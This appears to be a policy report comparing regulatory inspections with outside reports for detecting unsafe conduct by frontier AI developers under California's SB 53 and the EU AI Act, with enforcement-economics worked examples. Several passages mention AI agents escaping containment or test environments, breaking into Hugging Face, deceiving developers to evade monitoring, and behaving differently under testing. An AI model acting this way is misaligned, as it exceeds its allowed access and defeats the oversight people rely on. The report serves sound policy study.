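# Detecting unsafe conduct by AI developers: inspections versus reports from others

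## What counts as unsafe conduct by an AI developer, and who can see it?

Governments have begun to impose safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI systems, but these duties have little effect unless someone finds out when a company breaks them. An authority can look for violations itself, by demanding documents, visiting premises or testing models, or it can act on reports from employees, customers, people who have suffered harm, competitors, journalists or the company itself. Political scientists have long compared these two approaches to police patrols and fire alarms. Which approach suits AI depends largely on who can notice misconduct, and that varies a good deal with the kind of misconduct.

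### Developers, violations and incidents

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes these as the most capable foundation models, a wider class of models that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many applications.

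Laws differ in which developers they cover. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the text in AGORA's collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The European Union's AI Act regulates providers of "general-purpose AI models". Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

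A violation is a breach of a safety duty, whether or not it has caused harm. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, whether or not anyone broke a rule. A dangerous condition is a lasting situation that could cause harm but has not, such as an AI system having a working route to the internet that its operators believe they have closed. In road traffic, speeding is a violation, a crash is an incident, and a car's worn brakes are a dangerous condition.

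Legal definitions of an incident are often narrower than this. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares several definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, includes near harm as well as harm. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mainly covers harm that has already happened. SB 53 mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage, but it also counts a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if that materially raises catastrophic risk. A dangerous condition that has not led to an event falls outside all of these definitions, so incident reporting will tend to miss it, and finding it requires an inspection or a report from an insider.

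### Four violations and their witnesses

Four examples, each of them tied to a duty in SB 53, show how much the witnesses differ.

- A developer releases a model without a required test. SB 53 prescribes no particular test. It obliges a large developer to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it, so a test becomes compulsory because the developer has promised it.
- A developer publishes a false safety statement. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and about a large developer's compliance with its framework. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.
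- A developer fails to report an incident, for which the usual Californian deadline is 15 days after discovery.
- A developer runs AI agents inside the company without adequate containment. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little human direction, and containment means the technical barriers that keep them away from systems they have no business touching. SB 53 sets no containment standard. The framework must describe how the developer manages catastrophic risk from internal use, so here too the breach depends partly on what the company wrote.

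Judging only by what each group ordinarily has access to, the picture is roughly this:

| Violation | Well placed to notice | Might notice a part | Unlikely to notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release without a required test | Employees; outside evaluators who expected to run the test | Rivals and the public, by comparing published documents; customers and victims, if the model misbehaves | Cloud providers |
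| False safety statement | Employees who know the real results; outside evaluators whose findings it misstates | Customers, rivals and the public, if their own tests contradict it; victims of a harm it ruled out | Cloud providers |
| Unreported incident | Employees | Victims, customers and cloud providers who saw the event; the public, if the press covers it | Rivals; outside evaluators |
| Uncontained internal agents | Employees | Cloud providers, from odd traffic; outside evaluators with internal access; victims, once an agent gets out | Customers; rivals; the public |

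Employees are well placed every time, though no single employee sees everything. The middle column needs more explanation.

A skipped step can be visible from outside when the developer has published both its promise and an account of what it did. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put the model in that category, and the group saw no sign that the safeguards were in place. (The alleged gap was a missing safeguard rather than a missing test, but an outsider would look for either in the same way.)

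OpenAI disputes the charge. It says the safeguards apply only when a model can also work independently over long periods, and that this one showed no such ability in proxy tests or in the judgment of its own experts. It also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Midas Project had only the documents to work from. Assessing whether the expert judgment was sound would take people inside OpenAI or an authority that can demand the evidence.

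A failure to report an incident is hard to detect for a different reason, because someone has to know both that the incident happened and that the developer didn't report it. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a victim who knows what happened cannot look up whether the developer reported it. The state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, knows which incidents have been reported but may not know that an unreported one occurred.

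### Why internal use has fewer witnesses

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, list the signals that a public release produces: the product's arrival on the market, user reports, researchers' analyses, press coverage and competitors' scrutiny. A model that only the developer's own staff use produces none of them. Information leaves the company when the company decides to release it. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes the problem circular, since an authority needs information to oversee internal use but can get it only through oversight.

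SB 53 also requires less public disclosure about models that a developer uses only internally. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, which the law defines as making the model available to a third party. For internal use, a large developer instead sends the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of its risk assessments, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. The public therefore gets no information about the particular model to compare with the developer's framework, and the Midas Project's method relied entirely on that comparison.

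Internal models also tend to have fewer restraints. Companies often give their researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and some internal systems can alter code or launch training runs. Stix and Pistillo (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect companies to use their most advanced future systems internally before anyone else gets access. If they are right, a model will have the fewest outside witnesses when it is newest and least understood.

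Developers also have a reason to put less effort into containment. OpenAI has said that stronger security for testing and training its models took "substantial engineering work", according to Fortune (2026).

Staff who work with an agent every day may see more of what it does than any customer would, but they can still miss problems. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, told reporters for the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* that an agent can finish a task correctly and still have made a huge mistake along the way, which people find only by reading every step it took. Outsiders usually learn of weak containment when it fails and an incident has already happened, as in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

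### Inspections, reports and investigations

An inspection is a search for violations that the overseer starts without waiting for a complaint. The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set covered model security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. These requests are a form of inspection in which the office chooses the questions and the companies answer in writing.

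A third-party report is information about a possible violation that someone other than the developer as a company brings to the overseer. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* notes that the Commission has set up a Complaint Tool and a Whistleblower Tool to receive such reports. Employees count as third parties in this sense because they decide for themselves to report, without the company's approval and perhaps against its wishes.

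In a self-report, by contrast, the developer itself tells the overseer about an incident or violation, and management controls the timing and wording. The same engineer would be helping with a self-report if they drafted it as part of their job.

An investigation is an inquiry that an overseer opens because a report or incident suggests a possible violation. In January 2026 the Commission opened one into the social network X, under a different EU law, after manipulated sexual images linked to its AI tool Grok appeared on the platform. A demand for documents can be part of an inspection or an investigation, depending on what prompted the demand.

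Developers may also submit to an audit, in which an independent body, which the developer may pay, examines their claims or practices. The regulator learns from an audit only if it receives the findings. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted outside evaluators, but the Associated Press points out that the companies can limit what the evaluators see and can do without them.

### Detection and attribution

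Detection means learning that a violation or harm has occurred, while attribution means establishing which model, company and decision caused a harm. Either one can fail even when the other is easy.

Suppose a hospital discovers that an automated agent has copied its patient files. The hospital knows about the harm, but the agent worked through rented servers and could have used any of several companies' models. Even if the hospital identified the model, that alone would not show whether the fault lay in the developer's training and safeguards or in a customer's instructions.

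If a developer publishes a false account of its safety tests, the company's name on the document shows who is responsible. But nobody outside the company knows the account is false.

An employee's tip or an inspector's visit could expose the false account, but neither helps the hospital much until someone has some idea which developer to ask about.

### The gap between regulators and developers

Regulators know much less about AI systems than the companies that develop them. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to limited expertise inside government, poor visibility into proprietary systems and the companies' use of trade secrecy. It gives the example of a public warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that advanced AI could bring biosecurity risks. The evidence came from internal studies that the company had not published,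 so outsiders could not check even this voluntary warning.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what developers could tell governments: plans for coming training runs, results of internal safety tests, near misses, and occasions when the company's own safety procedures failed or were not used. Most of this information bears directly on whether a violation has occurred, and people outside the company can see very little of it.

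Money is part of the problem. Gailmard and colleagues compare the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million budget for fiscal year 2024 with a single $4 billion investment by Amazon in Anthropic, which is 400 times as large. The comparison is loose, because one figure is a year's budget and the other a one-off investment, much of which presumably paid for computing power that no regulator needs to match. But the gap is also wide in annual terms, since any company above California's revenue threshold for a large frontier developer takes in more than fifty times the institute's budget each year.

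The American institute's funding has not grown since. The institute has been renamed twice and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 the Associated Press put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of that of the UK's AI Security Institute. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The UK institute is a government research organisation that tests leading systems before their public release. Both bodies assess models but do not enforce a safety law against developers.

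The EU's AI Office enforces the AI Act with a small staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people days before the new powers began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a higher count of 71 because it covers the compliance and safety units together. About 40 more posts are to come during 2027, which would bring the total to roughly 111. A report by Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

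More staff at the AI Office would help uncover what a developer knows and keeps to itself, but developers also miss some harms. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents. The warning signs may be scattered among cloud providers, partner companies and businesses that build on the model, with no one seeing all of them. Harm spread thinly over many people may come to light only if some of them complain, however many staff the AI Office has.

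## When does waiting for reports beat inspecting?

McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, argued that US legislators had good reasons to prefer waiting for complaints about federal agencies to checking on the agencies themselves. Critics had long accused Congress of neglecting oversight because its members seemed to spend little time checking how agencies used the powers it had given them. McCubbins and Schwartz answered that these critics had overlooked oversight that relies on complaints. A regulator that waits for complaints can look negligent for the same reason.

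### Why legislators prefer fire alarms

In police-patrol oversight, Congress examines a sample of agency activity on its own initiative, hoping to find and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress steps in when someone complains. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine agency decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself.

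McCubbins and Schwartz assume that Congress can use patrols (inspecting), alarms (waiting for others to report) or a mix, and that agencies answer to Congress. They also assume that legislators want credit for benefits to potential supporters and want to avoid blame for harms to them. They conclude that legislators will prefer alarms. A patrol uses up scarce time on decisions that broke no rule, or that hurt nobody whose support the legislator wants. It can cover only a small sample, so it will probably miss some violations that do hurt supporters, and the legislator loses the credit for putting them right. With an alarm, somebody who cares has already found the problem, and most of the burden falls on the people who complain and on the agencies and courts that deal with them.

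Alarms can suit a legislator better than patrols even if they catch fewer violations, as long as they catch the ones that matter to the legislator's supporters. McCubbins and Schwartz think alarms also serve the public better on the whole, partly because Congress often writes vague goals, and a complaint forces someone to decide what a goal means in a particular case. The Midas Project's complaint, for instance, led OpenAI to say how it read an ambiguous passage in its safety framework.

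The argument for waiting for reports depends heavily on who suffers from a violation and whether they can complain. Hall and Miler (2008), who study when legislators intervene in agency decisions, read McCubbins and Schwartz as claiming that disaffected interests will "invariably" sound the alarm. For that to be true, a violation has to hurt someone who notices the injury, knows whom to blame and can complain.

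In the original setting, it was easy to know whom to blame, because a federal agency that issues a rule or refuses a licence puts its name on the decision. An AI developer that skips a test doesn't announce it, and a model can do harm without anyone knowing which company trained it. Nobody has a grievance about a dangerous condition until it hurts someone. Because a safety regulator's purpose is to prevent that injury, it can't ignore such conditions the way a legislator looking for credit can.

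Someone also has to act on the reports. Hall and Miler point out that procedures reduce the need for legislators to intervene but do not remove it. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports from frontier developers, but it only "may" review those from members of the public. The reporting form must also ask why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident and whether it involved the internal use of a model. A victim might well be unable to answer either question.

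### When an overseer can believe an alarm

People who complain have their own aims. A rival, for example, gains from an investigation of its competitor even if the competitor did nothing wrong. In *Learning from Oversight*, Lupia and McCubbins (1994) asked when a legislator who knows less than a bureaucrat can learn from a third party who might be lying. Scholars of delegation were then divided between those who assumed that bureaucrats would systematically use their expertise to mislead legislators and those who assumed that oversight was enough to stop them.

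In outline, they answer that the legislator can learn from a report if the informant wants roughly what the legislator wants, faces a penalty for lying, or has to give up more to make the report than a false one would be worth. If none of these holds, the report gives the legislator no reason to change their mind.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model release in ten breaks a safety duty. An engineer reports 60% of the releases that do, but only 3% of those that don't, because a false accusation could end her career. A rival company also reports 60% of the violations, but it accuses 40% of the releases that comply as well. The engineer's report raises the probability of a violation from 10% to 69%, while the rival's raises it to only 14%. A regulator that investigates every complaint from the rival will therefore find no violation six times out of seven.

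An overseer doesn't need to trust a reporter whose claim it can easily check. The Midas Project based its claims on published documents, so its motives hardly mattered. But when an engineer makes a claim about unpublished test results, the overseer has to believe her at least enough to demand the results.

### Common-interest risks and the four violations

The California policy report carries this line of thought over to AI. Bommasani and colleagues discuss adverse event reporting, in which developers and users tell a government body about harms that occur once a model is in use. They warn that people often fail to report even when the law obliges them to, and cite evidence of low compliance in the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines. They conclude that such systems may work better for "common interest risks", where those who would report a harm share an interest in reporting it. (They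 add that incentives such as safe harbours, which shield a reporter from penalties, might help where the interest is missing.)

Closeness of interests makes a report credible in Lupia and McCubbins, and it makes someone willing to send one in the California report.

Bommasani and colleagues also think reporting would be relatively cheap, since the government mostly receives information rather than looking for it. Gailmard and colleagues argue that licensing, auditing and active monitoring need upfront funding for staff and technology, and that governments tend to cut this funding when budgets are tight. But the saving ends once reports arrive and have to be reviewed. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering and reviewing mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far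 larger.

Someone can want a risk reduced without wanting it reported, which weakens the common-interest argument. The four violations described earlier (a skipped test, a false safety statement, an unreported incident and uncontained internal agents) illustrate this.

The case for waiting for reports is probably strongest for uncontained agents. Agents that get loose can damage the developer's own code and data, so its managers want the barriers to hold as much as any regulator does. They may still prefer to repair the barriers quietly, because a report can bring an investigation, bad press and limits on the company's work. Developers have more reason to report a fault in software that several of them use, because a warning protects them all without embarrassing any one company.

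A developer that skips a required test usually does so to save time or money, and would lose that saving by reporting itself. An outside evaluator who expected to run the test may want the regulator to know, but may also need the developer's cooperation on its next model. Customers want almost exactly what the regulator wants, but most do not know that the test was due.

When a company makes a false safety statement, its management has little common interest with the regulator, because the company was trying to avoid publishing the truth. Whether the regulator gets a report depends on a few employees, who may both care about safety and own shares in the company.

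If a developer doesn't report an incident, a victim can. Most victims have a reason to complain because they want compensation or an end to the harm. But some would rather keep quiet. For example, a bank might not want its customers to learn that an AI agent had been inside its systems.

The claim that waiting for reports beats inspecting holds reasonably well for accidents that hurt outsiders who can recognise them, and for technical hazards that developers share. It holds poorly for skipped tests and false statements, because most people who share the regulator's interests can't detect them. Bommasani and colleagues say that a reporter must be equipped to monitor for an event as well as willing to report it.

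### What a violation costs on average

Economists approach the problem from the other end and ask whether the prospect of a penalty changes what a firm decides to do. The economist Gary Becker gave the question its modern form in 1968. In the version set out by Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a party that cares only about averages commits a harmful act if

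g > p × f

where g is its gain, p is the probability that it will have to pay, and f is the fine. The product p × f is the expected penalty. A firm that would save $2 million by breaking a rule, with a 10% chance of a $15 million fine, faces an expected penalty of $1.5 million and breaks the rule.

In this calculation, deterrence depends only on the fine multiplied by the probability of detection, so a regulator can raise one and lower the other. Doubling the fine and halving the probability deters just as well and costs less, since detection takes staff and a larger fine takes almost none. By this logic, the regulator should set the highest possible fine and do very little detection. Polinsky and Shavell describe several reasons not to go that far, including that offenders may dislike risk and that no one can pay more than they own. Once the fine has reached its limit, a regulator that wants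 more deterrence has to find more violations.

They also calculate that the best fine for an act that causes harm h is h/p, because the expected penalty then equals the harm. If the harm is uncertain, h is the expected harm, so a violation that adds a 1% chance of a $1 billion disaster counts as $10 million of harm.

When an authority has trouble establishing who was responsible, the probability of a fine may have two parts, the chance of detection (p) and the chance that an investigation ends in a fine (q). Polinsky and Shavell then divide the harm by p × q and the cost of the investigation by q. If only 30% of investigations succeed, each fine has to cover the cost of more than three investigations.

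The other refinement accounts for mistakes. Fining an innocent firm weakens deterrence just as letting a guilty one go does, because a firm gains less from obeying the rules if it may be fined anyway. Polinsky and Shavell therefore multiply the expected penalty by 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. If investigators wrongly clear 30% of the guilty developers they investigate and wrongly blame 30% of the innocent ones, deterrence falls to 40% of what it would be without errors.

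Polinsky and Shavell use the same reasoning to explain why the state enforces some laws itself and leaves others to private lawsuits. The victim of a broken contract knows who broke it, so the state can rely on the victim to sue. The case for public enforcement is stronger when victims can't easily identify who injured them. Offering a reward to anyone who finds the culprit is an imperfect substitute because too many people may join the search, no private searcher can capture the full value of something like a fingerprint database, and governments are reluctant to let private parties use force. This reasoning supports public investigators as much as inspectors, so it doesn't show which of the two an AI regulator should hire.

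### What inspections and investigations can take into account

Shavell (1991), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, distinguishes specific enforcement, which is effort aimed at one kind of offence, from general enforcement, which raises the chance of catching any of several kinds. A police officer on the beat does general enforcement, since the officer may notice speeding, littering and burglary in one afternoon.

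The difference affects how large fines should be. Under specific enforcement, a regulator can set the probability of detection separately for each offence, so Becker's logic applies to each one and Shavell finds that extreme sanctions are best for all of them. Under general enforcement, a single probability applies to all offences. It has to be high enough to deter the worst ones, for which the fine is already at its limit. At that probability, smaller fines are enough to deter smaller offences, so sanctions should rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the most harmful acts.

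An inspector who reads a developer's release records is doing general enforcement, because the same records could show a skipped test, a misdescribed result and an unreported incident. The AI Office's letters to companies that had not published training-data summaries were closer to specific enforcement.

In *Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1992) compare monitoring, which this report calls inspection, with investigation. Inspectors start work before they know what they will find, so the amount of inspection can't depend on how serious an offence turns out to be. The advantage of investigation is that it starts from a report, so the regulator can put more effort into a serious case than a trivial one. The regulator must still inspect if people don't adequately report offences of some degrees of severity, or if investigations cost too much.

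When a regulator uses both monitoring and investigation, Mookherjee and Png recommend deterring small offences through monitoring alone, with fines graduated by severity. For large offences, they recommend setting the fine as high as the law allows and varying how often the regulator investigates.

Suppose the law caps fines at $1 million and inspectors find 10% of violations. For a violation that does $40,000 of harm, a fine of $400,000 produces an expected penalty of $40,000, and no investigation is necessary. For a violation that does $300,000 of harm, even the maximum fine produces an expected penalty of only $100,000, so the regulator needs enough investigations to raise the total chance of a fine to 30%.

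The advice to investigate large offences fits AI awkwardly in one respect, because it assumes that someone reports the offence and that the report shows roughly how large it was. Two developers may skip the same test, one with a harmless model and one with a model that could help someone attack a power grid. The two violations look identical until something goes wrong, so a regulator that waited for harm to show how severe the offence was might learn too late. It is also possible that nobody would report either violation. Some of the most serious AI violations therefore meet Mookherjee and Png's condition for monitoring, which is that reports of them are inadequate.

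Inspections can also miss unsafe conduct that is hard to specify in a rule. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a factory that has to install a scrubber to clean its emissions. An inspector can easily verify that the scrubber exists but may be unable to verify how well the factory maintains it, so the factory has little reason to clean it. Similarly, when a developer has promised to run a test, an inspector can confirm that the test took place more easily than that the staff tried hard to make the model fail.

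### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, and only the method applies to real cases. A developer can gain $10 million by breaking a safety duty, perhaps by releasing a model a month early.

For a report to end in a penalty, somebody has to see the harm, recognise it as something an AI system did wrong and report it, and the authority has to attribute it to the right developer. For a harm that is easy to see and trace, such as an agent deleting a customer's records during a session the customer started, the probabilities of these steps might be 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.9, so the chance of all four is about 0.30. For a hidden and diffuse harm, such as slightly worse advice to millions of people, they might be 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3, which multiply to 0.009.

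An inspector covers a quarter of the developer's activity and catches 40% of the violations there, so the chance of catching a given violation is 0.10. The calculation doesn't include the chance of identifying the developer responsible, because an inspector already knows whose records they are reading. Using 0.10 as the chance of a fine assumes that every violation found leads to one.

The table adds a harm that people see as often as the first one but the authority can attribute only 30% of the time.

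| How the violation comes to light | Calculation | Chance of a penalty | Fine equal to a $10 million gain on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report of a visible, traceable harm | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.30 | $33 million |
| Report of a visible harm that is hard to trace | 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.10 | $99 million |
| Report of a hidden, diffuse harm | 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 | 0.009 | $1.1 billion |
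| Inspection | 0.25 × 0.4 | 0.10 | $100 million |

On these figures, waiting for reports is three times as effective as inspecting when the harm is visible and traceable, and less than a tenth as effective when it is hidden and diffuse. When the harm is visible but hard to trace, the two are equally effective.

In the example, reports do better than inspection for the traceable harm as long as people see at least 27% of cases and the other three probabilities stay the same. For the diffuse harm, reports would do worse than inspection even if somebody saw every case, because so many cases fail at later steps that the chance of a penalty would be only 0.09.

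These comparisons leave out cost. A regulator with a small budget may prefer to rely on reports even where it would detect somewhat less unsafe conduct that way, since it would only have to pay for receiving and investigating them. It could also use reports to choose where to inspect, which would raise the 40%.

### The fines that the law allows

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). It applies when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, report an incident or comply with its own framework, or when it makes a forbidden statement. All four example violations can therefore lead to this penalty.

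A $1 million fine can't deter a $10 million gain, even if detection is certain. With the probabilities above, it deters gains of up to about $300,000 for the visible, traceable harm, $100,000 for a violation that only an inspection would find, and $9,000 for the diffuse harm. In California, the choice between reports and inspections therefore makes almost no difference to how well the fine deters a violation worth $10 million.

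Whether penalties would outweigh the $10 million gain depends largely on how a court would count violations. The state would have to collect the maximum penalty for 34 separate violations in the traceable case and for more than 1,100 in the diffuse one.

Legislators considered larger penalties. According to a California Legislature analysis, changes to the bill cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Under that rule, a first fine could have reached the $33 million in the table if the model's computing power cost about $330 million. To reach the fine needed for the diffuse harm, the computing power would have had to cost $11 billion.

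Article 101 of the EU's AI Act limits fines on providers of general-purpose models to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum grows with the company. Leaving exchange rates aside, a fine of $33 million is possible once turnover reaches $1.1 billion, and a fine of $100 million once it reaches $3.3 billion. The $1.1 billion fine for the diffuse harm requires a turnover of $37 billion. For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, so the authority needs at least a 1.7% chance of detecting the $10 million violation to deter it. In the example, inspections and reports of visible harms would reach that probability but reports of diffuse harms would not, so under the EU rules the choice between inspections and reports can determine whether a developer complies.

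A fine that reaches its cap too early also weakens what Polinsky and Shavell call marginal deterrence, which means giving those who will offend anyway a reason to do less harm. That requires penalties to rise with severity. SB 53 does make the fine depend on severity, but a range of zero to $1 million has to cover everything from a late document to a concealed catastrophe. The fine gives a developer that already expects the maximum no reason to avoid doing more harm. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, study acts that an authority monitors at a single rate but can prosecute and punish at different rates. They find that the authority should leave some very minor acts legal.

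Besides paying a fine, a developer that commits a violation may lose customers, face lawsuits from victims or have to delay its next model. Article 93 of the AI Act also lets the Commission ask a provider to withdraw a model from the market. These losses might well exceed $1 million, but most of them also depend on someone discovering the violation, so the same probabilities apply.

### What the independence assumption hides

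Multiplying the four probabilities is exactly right if each one is conditional on the earlier steps, so that 0.7, for example, is the share of harms already seen that somebody also recognises. The calculation assumes independence when each number is an average from a different source, or when a policy changes one number and the others are kept fixed.

Averages can badly misstate the chance that a harm ends in a penalty. Suppose half of all harms are conspicuous, with a 90% chance of passing each of the four stages, and half are obscure, with a 10% chance at each. The average chance at each stage is 50%, and multiplying the four averages gives about 6%. The true share of harms that end in a penalty is 33%, about five times as high, because the same harms tend to pass or fail at every stage. The 33% is misleading too, because a developer usually has some idea which kind of harm it is risking,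 and the chance of a penalty is 66% for conspicuous harms but 0.01% for obscure ones.

Witnesses' decisions to report can also be correlated. If five engineers know about a violation and each independently has a 20% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 67%. If all five fear the same manager, or each leaves reporting to the others, the chance could be close to 20%.

If yearly inspections each have an independent 10% chance of catching a violation, the chance over five years is 41%. But an inspector who doesn't know how to find a certain kind of violation will probably miss it every year. Deterrence also depends on whether the developer can predict which quarter of its activity will be inspected. If it can't, a fine of $100 million is needed for all of its activity. If it can, $25 million is enough to deter violations in that quarter, but nothing deters them in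 the rest. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Lando and Shavell (2004) show that concentrating inspections this way can sometimes be the better use of a limited budget. The case for doing so is weaker when the uninspected activity could cause a catastrophe.

A regulator also cannot easily learn the 25% and the 40% from results. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014) model an authority that hires an agent to monitor and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. Different levels of effort can produce the same number of catches, because a careful agent deters most offenders and a lazy one misses them. A year without findings at an AI developer could likewise mean that inspectors deterred unsafe conduct or that they missed it.

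The largest omission is that firms respond to enforcement. Heyes (1994) describes extensive anecdotal evidence that companies in the United States and elsewhere have made their activities harder for environmental inspectors to inspect. An AI developer might keep its logs for a shorter time or put fewer doubts in writing. In the example, a developer that halves the chance of a penalty saves $5 million on average, so concealment is worthwhile if it costs less than that. If the regulator doubles the fine to compensate, the saving rises to $10 million. Polinsky and Shavell note that very high sanctions may also make juries less willing to convict. If so, a billion-dollar fine for a diffuse harm, set that high because a penalty is unlikely, would make a penalty even less likely.

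## What can inspectors and auditors see inside an AI developer?

The worked example assumed that an inspector finds 40% of the violations in the activity they examine. The actual share depends on what the inspector can see. An inspector who reads only the developer's own account of its safety work will probably find less than 40%, while one who can search its logs and question its engineers may find much more.

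### An inspection from start to finish

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission several legal powers over general-purpose models. Under Article 91 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can ask a provider for documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Each request must include a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Act's scientific panel of independent experts raises an alert, the Commission can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. Under Article 93 it can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict or withdraw the model.

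The AI Office also has to decide whom to inspect. For its questions about training data in August 2026, it picked companies that had not published summaries and had stayed out of informal talks about compliance. Missing summaries are easy to spot, but this method would miss a developer that publishes every document on time and fills one of them with false claims. The safety questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that received requests, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

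It is not clear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler notes that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems that the office supervises, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if its reply is misleading. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. The companies answered anyway. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the office was analysing their replies.

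If the Commission goes on to test a model, it can ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. Models may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, so a good result is weaker evidence than it looks. Articles 91 to 93 do not mention entering a developer's offices or interviewing its staff, both of which EU competition inspectors can do. The AI Office will therefore learn what an engineer knows only if the company includes it in a written answer or the engineer reports it independently.

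To reach a finding, the office has to compare this evidence with a duty, which is easy when a document is missing but hard when the duty is to reduce a risk adequately. The Commission was still asking questions on 6 November 2026, when it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further ones about agents that had escaped from test environments. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents but that her officials lacked an overall picture, partly because developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Written requests can't solve that problem, because developers can't provide information about incidents they haven't noticed.

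The AI Office's legal power over agents that a developer uses internally is disputed. The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, specialists therefore doubt that the Act covers the break-ins by test agents, while a Commission official argues that it can apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluation before release among the Commission's new powers. If the specialists are right, the AI Office has the least authority over what developers do before release, which is also what the fewest outsiders see.

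California's SB 53 has no counterpart to Article 92, but the state can sue. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A lawsuit lets the state demand internal documents, but the state normally needs some sign of wrongdoing before it sues.

### What each kind of access can reveal

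The table compares five kinds of access across the four example violations. The entries are judgments rather than measurements, made on the assumption that the developer has not falsified its records.

| Access | Release without a required test | False safety statement | Unreported incident | Uncontained internal agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Yes, if the inspector knows which test was due | Yes, if they include the original results | Only if staff wrote the incident up | Partly: they describe the barriers but don't prove that they hold |
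| Model queries | No | Sometimes, when a new test contradicts the claim | No | Partly: they show what a model will attempt |
| Internal logs | Yes, because test runs leave records | Yes, for claims about tests or monitoring | Yes, if the developer kept the right logs | Yes, if someone recognises the odd traffic |
| Staff interviews | Yes, if staff speak freely | Yes, if staff speak freely | Yes, if staff noticed it | Partly: staff know only the weaknesses they have found |
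| Permanent presence | Yes, perhaps before the release | Yes, perhaps before publication | Yes, perhaps before the reporting deadline | Yes, including barriers that weaken over time |

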